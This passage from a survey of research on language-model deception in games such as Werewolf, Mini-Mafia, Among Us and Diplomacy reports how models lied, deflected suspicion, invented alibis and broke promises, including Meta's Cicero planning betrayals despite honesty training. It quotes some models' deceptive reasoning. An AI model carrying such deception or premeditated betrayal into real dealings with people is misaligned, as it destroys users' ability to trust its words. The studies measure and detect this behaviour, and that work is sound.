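As a werewolf, GPT-4 chose a deceptive tactic 75 per cent of the time, most often deceptive evidence, which includes false claims about roles and night actions. It used deceptive tactics 23 per cent of the time as the robber and less than 2 per cent as the troublemaker, who swaps two other players' roles without looking at them. Jin and colleagues point out that the robber and the insomniac can discover that they have become werewolves. GPT-4 seems to have adjusted its choices to the role it thought it held.

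Falsification was rare in the Among Us results, but the difference is weak evidence that GPT-4 lies more readily than Llama 3.2, because each study could find only the behaviours on its list. GPT-4 chose from a menu that included deceptive evidence but no vague answer, while Milkowski and Weninger's judge had a label for vagueness but none for honesty. The table also records GPT-4's plans, and nobody checked whether each message carried them out.

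Models without such a menu were less likely to claim a false role. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the player is a robber who has taken a werewolf's place during the night. When a separately trained program supplied its tactics, the player posed as the seer and vouched for another player. Without that program, it truthfully announced the swap but didn't say it had become a werewolf. Jin and colleagues say that players without the program tended to report their real night action while trying to hide their new role.

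A false role claim can also expose the player who makes it. In another of their games, Player 1 starts as the robber, swaps with Player 4 and becomes a werewolf. It then claims to be the seer and says it checked Player 5 and saw the insomniac. Player 2 knows this is false, because it started as the game's only insomniac, and challenges the claim. In the next round Player 1 admits that it is not the seer and that it swapped with Player 4, but not that it became a werewolf. Another player has already named Player 4 as a werewolf, so Player 5 works out that Player 1 must now be one. Player 1 ties for the most votes and its team loses.

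Player 1 might have done better to leave the others unsure. Jin and colleagues analyse a three-player game with two werewolves and a robber, who may have swapped with one of them. After the discussion, the original werewolves give probability α to the robber not having swapped. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the robber's expected payoff in the equilibrium they study is:

1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

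The formula applies for α between 1/4 and 1/2. The payoff is −1 when α is 1/4, 0.25 when it is 1/3 and 1 when it is 1/2. So if the others think there is a 50% chance that no swap took place, the robber can be sure of winning, whatever it really did. The result comes from a very small game and concerns beliefs rather than wording, but it shows that a deceiver can sometimes win without being fully believed.

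By 2025, some models could use a false role claim effectively. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had ten models play Mini-Mafia, a game with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always identifies the mafioso. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The detective can name the mafioso to the remaining villager, so the mafioso has to make the villager doubt a true accusation.

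In one game, the detective, Bob, correctly accuses Alice, played by DeepSeek V3.1. Alice replies that she is the real detective and that she checked Diana, who is a villager. Diana knows this is her role, so she believes Alice and votes against Bob. But Alice could work out Diana's role by elimination once Bob had claimed to be the detective. Unlike the false seer in the earlier game, she invented a check whose result the deciding voter knew to be true. Costa and Vicente chose this transcript for its entertainment value, so it shows that a model can use this tactic but not how often models do.

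### Deceiving and being believed

Mini-Mafia is more useful for separating a deceiver's skill from its listeners' weaknesses. Costa and Vicente describe the mafioso's probability of winning, p, with three numbers: m for the mafioso's ability to deceive, d for the detective's ability to reveal what it knows, and v for how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d.

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

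If the villager votes at random, v is 0 and the mafioso wins half the time. If the detective is one point better than the mafioso (m − d = −1), the mafioso wins 27 per cent of games when v is 1 and 12 per cent when v is 2. Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games covering 140 combinations of models. For combinations left out of the fit, its error was 77 per cent lower than that of a constant forecast. The formula was less accurate where it predicted that the mafioso would nearly always win.

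In the raw results, the mafioso's success depended heavily on who was listening. DeepSeek V3.1 won 58 of 100 games as the mafioso when GPT-4.1 Mini played both the detective and the villager, but only 20 when xAI's Grok 3 Mini played both. Replacing DeepSeek with Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest deceiver overall, lowered the wins against GPT-4.1 Mini by the same amount, from 58 to 20. In Milkowski and Weninger's Among Us games, where one model played everyone, a poor story could succeed because the listeners were equally poor at judging it.

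Being good at deceiving does not make a model good at detecting deception. As mafiosi, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini had almost the same number of wins in 500 games, 178 and 177. As villagers, Grok identified the mafioso 86 per cent of the time, the best result of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 51 per cent of the time, which was the worst result and about as good as guessing.

One published transcript shows that a mafioso may need to say little in its own defense. The mafioso, played by the small model Mistral 7B, responds to the detective's accusation by describing a dream about a red rose and a moonlit grave. The villager, played by GPT-5 Mini, calls the dream odd and says it isn't evidence, but still votes against the detective. Each of the three players receives one vote, and the mafioso loses only because the random tie-break goes against it.

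Mafiosi also won more often when they spoke last and nobody could answer them before the vote, taking 41 per cent of those games compared with 35 per cent overall. The prompt affected which models deceived best. Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with one of 12 words plus the player's memory, and the models' deception scores under the two prompts correlated at only about 0.5.

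## Shifting suspicion onto other players

Because a meeting usually ends in a vote, a deceiver only has to look less guilty than someone else. Deflection, or moving suspicion from oneself to another player, can therefore work even when the deceiver's own story is weak. If the group votes that player out, the deceiver also has one fewer opponent. Accusing someone is risky, though, because it draws attention to the accuser and the accused player can answer back.

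### Forms of deflection

Suppose again that Blue has killed someone in Electrical and Green has found the body. Blue's simplest way to deflect is a counter-accusation. Strictly, this means accusing someone in reply to an accusation, but Ahn and colleagues use the label whenever an impostor accuses an innocent player in a meeting. One example is the earlier remark that Jason has been quiet, which he can't disprove even if he denies being the killer.

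Invented eyewitness testimony is riskier. If Blue says it saw Red run out of Electrical, the accusation is much more serious, but Red and anyone who was with Red at the time know that it is false.

Blue can also use a player's own statements to accuse them. If Red says it was doing a task next to Electrical, Blue could reply that anyone who was really there would have found the body first. Blue needs no evidence of its own for this, and each detail Red adds gives Blue more to use. Ahn and colleagues recommend almost exactly this argument in one of the prompts they wrote for impostors.

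In one of their games, the impostors combined these moves. Olivia, an impostor, killed a crewmate while nobody else was around. At the next meeting, the impostors gave false alibis, invented a sighting and made accusations, and the group expelled Martin, who was innocent. After a second killing, the other impostor, James, came under suspicion. He first conceded a point: "I understand your concern about me near two bodies". He then gave an alibi, which Olivia supported, and accused Steve, who had reported the second body. The group expelled Steve, and the impostors won.

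Impostors can also gain credibility by casting suspicion on a teammate. In another game, an impostor said of its partner, "It's strange that Olivia found the body near Weapons", and suggested checking the security cameras. The LLM judge labelled this as hedged speech because the speaker stopped short of an accusation. Giving up a partner makes winning harder, because two impostors win once only two crewmates are left, but a lone impostor has to get the number down to one. Some attacks on teammates are just confusion. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, played both impostors, one of them, Olivia, voted for the other, James, who asked her "why not vote for yourself?" and then voted for her.

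An impostor that reports its own kill can give its account first and look like an innocent player who found the body. One wrote in its private reasoning, "Reporting the nearby corpse immediately allows me to control the narrative and deflect suspicion." The model may have taken this idea from its prompt, which included the point that self-reporting can deflect suspicion.

Finally, an impostor can call a meeting to steer the vote. For example, Blue could press the emergency button before anyone finds the body and open the discussion with a story that casts suspicion on Red. Impostors in MineAmongUs had no routine for pressing the button, so the few cases the judge labelled as this tactic probably began with a reported body.

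### Deflection in MineAmongUs

Each game in MineAmongUs, the Minecraft version of Among Us, has six crewmates and two impostors. Each crewmate has three tasks, which it completes by standing at a station for a set time. Impostors kill with a sword and must wait three minutes between kills. When someone calls a meeting, the program moves the survivors to the cafeteria, where each can speak up to three times before the vote.

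The models receive images of what their characters can see, and the program also tells them where it last located the other players. Without those locations, impostors killed nobody in ten trial games.

The first experiment had 192 games. GPT-4.1-mini played every character in half of them, and Qwen3.6-27B played every character in the other half. Ahn and colleagues varied the impostors' memory and planning, whether they reflected after meetings, and whether their prompts described deception tactics. Impostors won 87 games (45 per cent).

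Of the impostors' coded moves, 36.9 per cent were verbal falsification, 29.2 per cent were pursuing and killing victims, and 28.2 per cent were blending in, mostly by faking tasks. The rest were concealment (2.7 per cent), handling bodies and meetings (2.3 per cent) and equivocation (0.6 per cent).

The table shows how often impostors used each form of deflection. The last two columns give the correlation (from −1 to 1) between how often they used it in a game and whether they won. The 576 games come from a second experiment with other models.

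| Tactic | Uses in 192 games | Uses per game | Correlation with winning, 192 games | Correlation with winning, 576 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-accusation | 1,610 | 8.4 | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Invented eyewitness testimony | 369 | 1.9 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Turning a player's words against them | 286 | 1.5 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Invented pattern or inconsistency | 219 | 1.1 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Accusing a teammate in a meeting | 92 | 0.48 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
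| Reporting one's own kill | 48 | 0.25 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Invented group consensus ("we all saw…") | 45 | 0.23 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Calling a meeting to steer the vote | 25 | 0.13 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Planned sacrifice of a teammate | 1 | 0.01 | −0.07 | +0.03 |

In their coded speech, impostors attacked others much more often than they gave false alibis. The six verbal tactics in the table account for 58 per cent of all verbal labels, and false alibis account for 15 per cent.

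The program may have encouraged the model to accuse other players. On every speaking turn, the model had to fill in a form with its message, its reasoning and the name of a player to cast suspicion on, though it could answer "none" for the name.

### Which tactics went with winning

In the first experiment, winning correlated most strongly with physical tactics around a kill: checking for witnesses beforehand (0.43), fleeing afterwards (0.41) and leaving the body unreported (0.27). Among verbal tactics, turning a player's words against them had the strongest correlation with winning, at 0.21.

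Even that may be weak evidence of how persuasive the tactic is. Impostors can accuse players only in meetings, which usually follow a kill, and 35 of the 192 games had no meeting. Games with more kills therefore tend to have more accusations, and kills also bring the impostors closer to winning.

Voting also decided few games directly. Crewmates won 105 games, seven by expelling both impostors and 98 by finishing their tasks. An impostor that argued badly could therefore survive and still lose. Deflection could also help impostors by getting an innocent crewmate expelled, which brings them as close to victory as a kill does.

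In the second experiment, 12 models each played as impostors against every model, including themselves, in 1,152 games overall. Ahn and colleagues then labelled the impostors' moves in 96 games for each of six models, the three that won most often as impostors and the three that won least often. The table gives each type of move as a percentage of the model's labelled moves.

| Impostors' model | Games won | Falsification | Blending in | Pursuit and killing | Concealment | Equivocation | Bodies and meetings |
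|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 29.3 | 39.7 | 27.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.7% | 43.2 | 25.3 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.6% | 33.2 | 38.4 | 19.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% | 50.7 | 14.5 | 30.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% | 43.5 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 36.5% | 34.7 | 29.2 | 31.7 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

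The best and worst models differed most clearly in how often they faked tasks. The three best faked 12.6 tasks per game on average, and the three worst faked 1.9. The best models also checked for witnesses more often before killing, 1.7 times per game compared with 0.6 for the worst.

The best and worst models made counter-accusations at similar rates, 7.2 and 7.6 per game respectively. But the best models invented more patterns and inconsistencies as grounds for accusations (1.3 per game compared with 0.9) and accused their own teammates less often (0.08 compared with 0.47).

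These comparisons cover only six models, too few for the 0.72 correlation between faking tasks and winning to be statistically significant by the usual threshold, which would require a correlation above about 0.81. Kimi K2.5 faked only 3.8 tasks per game and still won two-thirds of its games, with much of its deception taking place in meetings. Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on falsification even more but won fewer than half of its games, so frequent lying did not reliably help or hurt a model's chances of winning.

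Ahn and colleagues say that the winners did not hedge defensively. That is true of Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest share of concealment of all six models.

An extra test with GPT-5-mini suggests that an impostor can be too careful. When Ahn and colleagues had the model reason for longer before acting, its win rate as an impostor fell from 58 to 21 per cent over 24 games. In its plans, it repeatedly put off kills until there were no witnesses, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks.

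Models that won often as impostors also tended to win often as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71 across the 12 models). This may mostly reflect general skill at the game, since crewmates can win by navigating the map and finishing tasks. The correlation therefore doesn't show that good liars are also good at detecting lies, and Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia results gave reason to doubt that they are.

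Win rates and tactic frequencies also can't show whether an accusation changed anyone's mind. Mirakhor (2026), in a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, measures this more directly with a benchmark called AmongUs-X. Players report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, so influence and deception can be measured separately from winning. The benchmark covers more than 8,700 games and 21 model families.

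### Prompts with and without deception tactics

In half of the 192 games in the first experiment, the meeting prompt called the impostor "a skilled liar" and described deception tactics, with examples for some of them. The tactics included building a case against one player and turning attention back on any accuser. The prompt also gave "I wasn't near there" as an example of an alibi that was too vague. In the other half, the prompt included the rules, the role and the instruction not to be discovered, but it didn't explain how to deceive anyone.

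The advice didn't help overall. Impostors won 40 of 96 games with it and 47 of 96 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect varied by model. Qwen3.6-27B won 19 of 48 games with the advice and 27 of 48 without it, while GPT-4.1-mini won 21 with it and 20 without it. In a follow-up, Gemini 3 Flash did 11 percentage points better with the advice, and Gemma 4 31B did 10 points better.

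Behaviour also differed between prompts. Impostors that received only the rules stalked more, made more kills after checking for witnesses, fled more often and left more bodies unreported. These four physical tactics were the ones most strongly associated with winning in this experiment.

Models deflected suspicion even without the advice. Every impostor in the second experiment received the rules-only meeting prompt, and both the best and the worst models still made more than seven counter-accusations per game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us* (2025) similarly reports that open-weight models playing a text version of the game came up with deceptive ideas like those of human players. Their prompts gave only the rules, with no examples, suggested ideas or personalities.

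The rules-only impostors in MineAmongUs still received the advice about faking tasks and self-reporting, because it came in other prompts. Their accusations in meetings are therefore better evidence of what models do unprompted than their fake tasks or self-reports are.

### Why two Among Us studies disagree about equivocation

Milkowski and Weninger put equivocation at 91 per cent, while MineAmongUs puts it at 0.6 per cent. Part of the gap arises because MineAmongUs includes physical moves in the total and counts hedged speech as concealment. The table shows the effect of removing these differences one at a time, using the 192 games in the first experiment.

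| Way of counting | Falsification | Concealment | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coded moves | 36.9% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Verbal moves only | 91.8% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Verbal moves only, with hedged speech as equivocation | 91.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |

These changes leave most of the gap in place. The breadth of the falsification category matters much more, because it covers accusations and support for a teammate even when the speaker makes no false factual claim. Also moving all the counter-accusations and expressions of support to equivocation would raise its share to 62 per cent of verbal moves. That is an upper limit, since some of those statements must have contained lies.

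Categories explain only part of the difference, because the impostors in MineAmongUs also seem to have lied more often. Four of the MineAmongUs tactics always involve a false claim: false alibis, invented sightings, invented patterns and invented consensus. The judge found 1,325 cases of these, or about seven per game, although one statement can count more than once. Milkowski and Weninger's percentages imply fewer than one falsification per game.

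Ahn and colleagues suggest that impostors with a body to control have less need to hedge, because they can respond to suspicion by pretending to work or leaving the scene. This might explain why they hedged less, but not why they told more lies. The choice of model is another possible cause, since Llama 3.2 is much weaker than most of the models in MineAmongUs.

The prompt that warned against vague alibis is unlikely to be the main reason. In the second experiment, no impostor received that warning, yet falsification still made up 91 to 98 per cent of verbal moves for each of the six models.

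How each judge treated ordinary talk probably matters more. The MineAmongUs judge labelled only impostors' remarks and was instructed to skip harmless ones, whereas Milkowski and Weninger's judge had no label for honest talk. The MineAmongUs result therefore covers only the impostors' remarks that the judge classified as deceptive. A fair test would have the same models play both games and use one coding scheme for all the transcripts.

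### How impostors and crewmates argue

Honest players also accuse others, so it helps to compare impostors with crewmates. *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) makes this comparison in a text-based game with four crewmates and one impostor. The study tested eight models (larger and smaller versions of Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) over 640 games. Impostors won 39 per cent of the games, and larger models won no more often than smaller ones.

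Gemini 1.5 Flash checked the discussions for 25 persuasion techniques. The players' prompts did not mention these techniques. It applied 23,571 labels, about 37 per game, and found every technique except humour, sarcasm and self-deprecation. The most common were appeals to logic and shifting the burden of proof, which means demanding that other players prove their innocence instead of presenting evidence against them.

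Crewmates appealed to logic and to their own credibility much more often than impostors did. Impostors often used distraction, deception and projection (accusing others of what the speaker is guilty of), all of which were uncommon among crewmates.

Some of the contrast between impostors and crewmates follows from how the techniques are defined. Crewmates have no killing of their own to project, so an accusation that counts as projection from an impostor can be an honest mistake from a crewmate. There were also four crewmates for every impostor, so raw totals would make most techniques look more common among crewmates even if both roles talked the same way. The impostors' greater use of distraction is more informative, because players in either role can change the subject.

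The labels are only moderately reliable. Idziejczak and colleagues compared them with human labels in 11 games and found an agreement of 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Researchers often want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. The low agreement is a bigger problem for the exact frequency of any one technique than for broad differences between the roles.

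Players who used more persuasive phrases were less likely to win, with a correlation of −0.24. A player under suspicion has more to answer and is also more likely to lose, which would produce the same pattern even if every argument helped a little. The correlation therefore does not establish that persuasion backfires.

Impostors also revealed their role in 31 games, 23 of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the impostor. In one, the impostor began its public message with "As Dave the impostor", apparently because its private planning had ended up in its answer. The other players noticed, and Dave tried to pass the remark off as a "meta-discussion" before they voted him out. Crewmates directly noticed such slips in only eight of the 31 games, which means that many accusations in these games came from players who had missed much better evidence.

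Faking tasks was less useful here than it seemed to be in MineAmongUs. As an impostor, GPT-4o faked tasks in 76 per cent of its rounds, and its games often reached the round limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 28 per cent and was the most successful impostor, winning 41 of 80 games. The rules may explain part of the difference between the two games, because crewmates win here when the limit is reached, whereas impostors do in MineAmongUs.

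### Accusing a player who wants to be accused

A werewolf who deflects suspicion usually benefits no matter which innocent player the others vote out. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Avni Mittal changed this by adding a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote it out, in which case everyone else loses. The werewolves still need to shift suspicion away from themselves, but without letting it fall on the Jester.

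Each game had six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and a Jester, but no seer. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B played 20 games each, with the same model in every role. In half of the games, the Jester's prompt included lessons that the model had written after earlier games.

The Jester won 55 per cent of the games, the villagers 37 per cent and the werewolves only 8 per cent. In 13 of their 20 games, GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day and immediately lost. Their prompt had included a warning that a suspicious-looking player might be the Jester. They also knew who their partner was, so they could tell that any other suspicious player was either innocent or the Jester.

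In a separate test, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play 11 games. The villagers won all of them. With no Jester, they could safely expel whoever looked most suspicious, and any deflection the werewolves attempted didn't save them.

The models differed in how they labelled their own deception. As the Jester, GPT-4.1 most often used the label "distortion", which rose from 47 per cent of its labels without lessons to 68 per cent with them. Llama most often used "misdirection", which rose from 40 to 57 per cent. DeepSeek used "fabrication" about 62 per cent of the time in both conditions, and GPT-4.1 never used it.

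Mittal concludes that the type of deception depends on the model rather than the role. GPT-4.1 is a partial exception. Its werewolves mostly reported "strategic deception" (misrepresenting their role, abilities or intentions), while its Jesters mostly reported distortion. The labels also overlap, since a false claim to be a villager could be either strategic deception or fabrication. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how they label their tactics.

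Whichever tactic a model preferred, its werewolves drew about as much suspicion as Jesters, who were trying to attract it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average suspicion of werewolves and Jesters ranged from about 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the model and whether the Jester had lessons. Average suspicion of villagers and doctors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

DeepSeek's lessons suggest one reason why. About 71 per cent of them involved imitating a werewolf. One advised the Jester, once the group had expelled the main suspect, to vote against someone else "to appear wolf-like by deflecting from the consensus". DeepSeek's Jesters won three of ten games without lessons and seven of ten with them. Ten games per condition are too few to show that any particular lesson helped, but the advice makes sense only if other players treat obvious deflection as a sign of guilt.

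## False alliances and broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy players can see every unit on the board, so they mostly deceive one another about what they will do next. This kind of deception is harder to establish than a false alibi, because a player who promises support and then attacks has clearly broken a promise but may have meant it at the time.

### One betrayal, step by step

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including private talks, without extra training. In one game, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 played France and Devstral-Small, a much smaller model, played Italy.

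In autumn 1906, France threatened to turn all its armies south unless Italy withdrew its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, France promised to send an army from Piedmont to Tuscany and to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. The offer was worse for Italy than it sounded, because Tuscany borders Rome.

Italy did everything France asked. France later wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and could move on Rome with support from a fleet. France invaded in spring 1908.

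Duffy and colleagues' account ends with the invasion, but a deceiver often has to explain itself afterwards. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, claimed it had attacked Russia because it expected Russia to attack first. Such an explanation is weak evidence of the real reason, since an attacker has an incentive to make its attack look defensive.

### Promises never meant and promises abandoned

France's diary is good evidence that it planned the invasion, but not that its offer was false. The entry describes the army as already in Tuscany, so France must have written it after making the offer. France may have wanted an army next to Rome from the start, or it may have noticed the opportunity a year later.

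Timing can show that a promise was deceptive if the plan to break it came first. Cicero had already planned to attack England when it promised to defend England in the North Sea. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack.

Planned orders can also help distinguish insincere promises from abandoned ones. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked human players to enter their intended moves before each round of talks. Suppose Germany enters an attack on Norway, promises England that it will move to Sweden instead, and then attacks Norway. The promise was probably insincere. If Germany had planned to move to Sweden but went to Denmark because of a threat from France, it abandoned a sincere promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues count both as deception, because England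 may rely on the promise either way. But a change of plan doesn't make the original promise insincere, although hiding the change from England could be deceptive.

Duffy and colleagues' software collects a third kind of evidence. After each round of talks, it prompts the model to write a private note summarising them and stating which agreed moves it intends to carry out. If a model has promised to support Italy, writes "I will not support Italy" in the note, and then withholds its support, it has broken the promise on purpose. But the model writes the note after making the promise, so the note can't rule out that the model meant the promise and then changed its mind.

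### Cicero's honesty training

Meta's Cicero, released in 2022, combined a language model with a planner that chose moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Its developers aimed to make it "largely honest and helpful" and claimed it would never intentionally backstab its allies. They trained it on a "truthful" subset of human messages and trained it to write messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

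For each message, Cicero's planner supplied a set of moves and its language model wrote text to fit them. The message matched Cicero's plan when it was written, but didn't commit Cicero to following that plan. If the plan changed after Cicero sent a promise, Cicero could break it.

A change of plan can't explain Cicero's false promise in the North Sea case, because Cicero planned to betray England before making the promise. One possible explanation is that the promise was conditional, since Cicero offered to defend England only if someone attacked. If such a promise doesn't correspond to any move in the current plan, training messages to match planned moves would do little to prevent it.

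Park and colleagues' other examples are more ambiguous. As France, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. That could have been bad faith or a change of plan. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes in another game, it told a human player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The claim was false, but Cicero may have had no information about the fault and produced a typical human excuse.

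Park and colleagues call Cicero "an expert liar" and say that repeated deception helped it win one game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Their examples refute the claim that Cicero would never intentionally betray an ally, but don't show how often it deceived people or how much it gained by doing so.

### Cicero in later games with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero broke its commitments in 24 further games. People filled 69 of the 168 seats and Cicero filled the rest. The players knew they were facing a bot and had only ten minutes per turn to negotiate. Cicero won 20 of the games.

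A program converted promises into moves and checked them against the sender's orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but the difference in the table mostly reflects how many messages each side sent. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for each person. Over a whole game, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per seat and people broke about 1.4.

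These counts are also rough. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only about half of the commitments the program flagged as broken were actually broken, and it missed 29 per cent of the broken commitments. It could recognise only promises about specific moves and looked back no further than the previous message. In one game, it missed a false agreement by a human playing Italy to ally with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and it could easily have missed the North Sea deception too.

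The evidence that Cicero was less persuasive is stronger. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that it hadn't already planned. People persuaded each other in 21.1 per cent of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9 per cent. Distrust of the bot may explain some of this difference, since people suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people.

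Cicero's success also seems to have come mostly from its moves rather than from persuasion. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres, the territories that players need to win, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. People may be easier to influence than copies of Cicero, but these results still make it doubtful that deception was the main reason Cicero won the game Park and colleagues describe. They are right, however, that Meta's training failed to prevent deception.

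### Promises by general-purpose models

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models that lacked Cicero's special planner. Each model played eight games as France, with up to three rounds of negotiation per turn. One instance of GPT-4o identified and classified France's promises. If there were several candidates, the researchers kept the one in which GPT-4o was most confident. A second instance compared the promises with France's next orders to judge whether France had kept them.

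The table gives the percentage of promises broken. Defence includes non-aggression pacts, and neutrality means staying out of a conflict. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are estimates based on how often they made and broke each type of promise.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 35.2 |
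| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 | about 44 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 | about 46 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 51.2 |

Kimi K2 broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini did, mainly because it broke promises of defence and neutrality far more often. Kimi also promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini, and all four models usually broke such promises, but this explains little of the gap. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48 per cent of them.

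The judges' labels are only moderately reliable. Duffy and colleagues compared the labels that three GPT-4o judges, identical except for their randomness settings, gave to 50 messages. The judges agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. These figures measure GPT-4o's consistency with itself, and people might label the same messages differently.

The method can also miss slow betrayals. It checks only the next set of orders, so it would not have counted France's 1908 invasion of Italy as breaking the 1906 agreement.

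### Betrayal, forgetting and bad orders

Many of the broken promises may have been mistakes. The second judge was told to count a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that promised support and then forgot, or wrote an invalid order, would look the same as one that had lied.

Support promises are especially easy to break by accident. The software lists the moves available to a model's own units but not how they can support another country's units, so the model has to work that out from the map. Duffy and colleagues found that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of all orders.

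Models may also lose track of their promises. The prompt includes a warning that they won't see the full negotiations when they write their orders, so they can easily miss a promise that isn't in the private summary.

Some "broken promises" may not have been promises. The first judge was told to count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements, but if France suggests a joint attack and Italy declines, France has no promise to keep. Conditional promises raise a similar problem because the second judge was asked to check the sender's actions, not whether the recipient had met the condition.

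Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom. The same pattern could arise without any strategy, because a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order at the right time. Many of the models, especially the smaller ones, left their units in place more than half the time.

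The neutrality figures are probably better evidence of betrayal than the overall rates, because breaking a neutrality promise usually takes an action, which a model is less likely to perform by accident. The models broke between 10 and 30 per cent of their neutrality promises. Even this isn't a rate of false promises, since a model may have meant to keep its promise and later changed its mind.

The software can replay a single turn dozens of times, so researchers could use it for a better test. They could replay the turns in which models broke promises of support, this time showing the models the exact order needed to keep each promise. If the models then kept many more of them, incompetence would explain much of the original rate of broken promises.

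### Whether breaking promises pays

Models that broke more promises didn't consistently score higher. Duffy and colleagues score each game by how long France survives and how many supply centres it holds, with a bonus for an early win. Kimi K2 averaged 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke more promises than Gemini but averaged only 31.1.

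The results for OpenAI's o3 are slight evidence that keeping good relations can put a player at a disadvantage. It scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi when players could negotiate, but 3.1 points more when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to attack its allies. Their explanation fits the scores, but they did not track o3's promises.

Kimi was also betrayed. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, it gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, but Russia then attacked Ankara and eliminated Turkey by autumn 1905. Duffy and colleagues infer that Kimi bullies weak opponents and gives in to strong ones. But Kimi was dominant in one game and under attack in the other, so its position may explain the difference.

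A separate experiment tested whether lies work when a model is told to use them. Every other country began as Turkey's enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to win them over. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time and did better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Mistral-Small played every country Turkey tried to persuade, so other models might have been harder to fool.

### Testing an offer before the orders

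A player who receives an offer has to judge whether it is sincere before seeing the proposer's orders. One simple test is to predict the proposer's moves and flag the offer if they differ from those promised. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tried this using Cicero to predict the moves and a small Llama model to compare them with the message. Only 15 per cent of the messages the test flagged were lies, and it caught only 6.5 per cent of all lies. Diplomacy usually offers several reasonable moves, so the prediction is often wrong even when the proposer is honest.

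Their main method instead asks what would happen if the recipient accepted and the proposer didn't keep its word. Let r′ and p′ be the moves that the offer assigns to the recipient and the proposer, and r and p the moves they would otherwise make. Cicero's planner estimates each player's future score, u, for different combinations of moves. Three quantities follow:

- bait = u_recipient(r′, p′) − u_recipient(r, p′)
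- switch = u_recipient(r′, p′) − u_recipient(r′, p)
- edge = u_proposer(r′, p) − u_proposer(r, p)

Suppose Austria asks Italy to join an attack. Italy's expected score is 7 if both carry out the plan and 5 if Austria does its part but Italy sticks to its own moves. The difference of 2 is the bait, which makes the offer attractive to Italy. If Italy joins in and Austria betrays it, Italy's score falls from 7 to 2, and this loss of 5 is the switch. Austria's expected score is 6 if it fools Italy and 4 if Italy ignores the offer, so its gain from the lie, called the edge, is 2.

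A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 human messages, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed the other 61 lies. Of the missed lies, 41 contained no proposal that the program could turn into moves.

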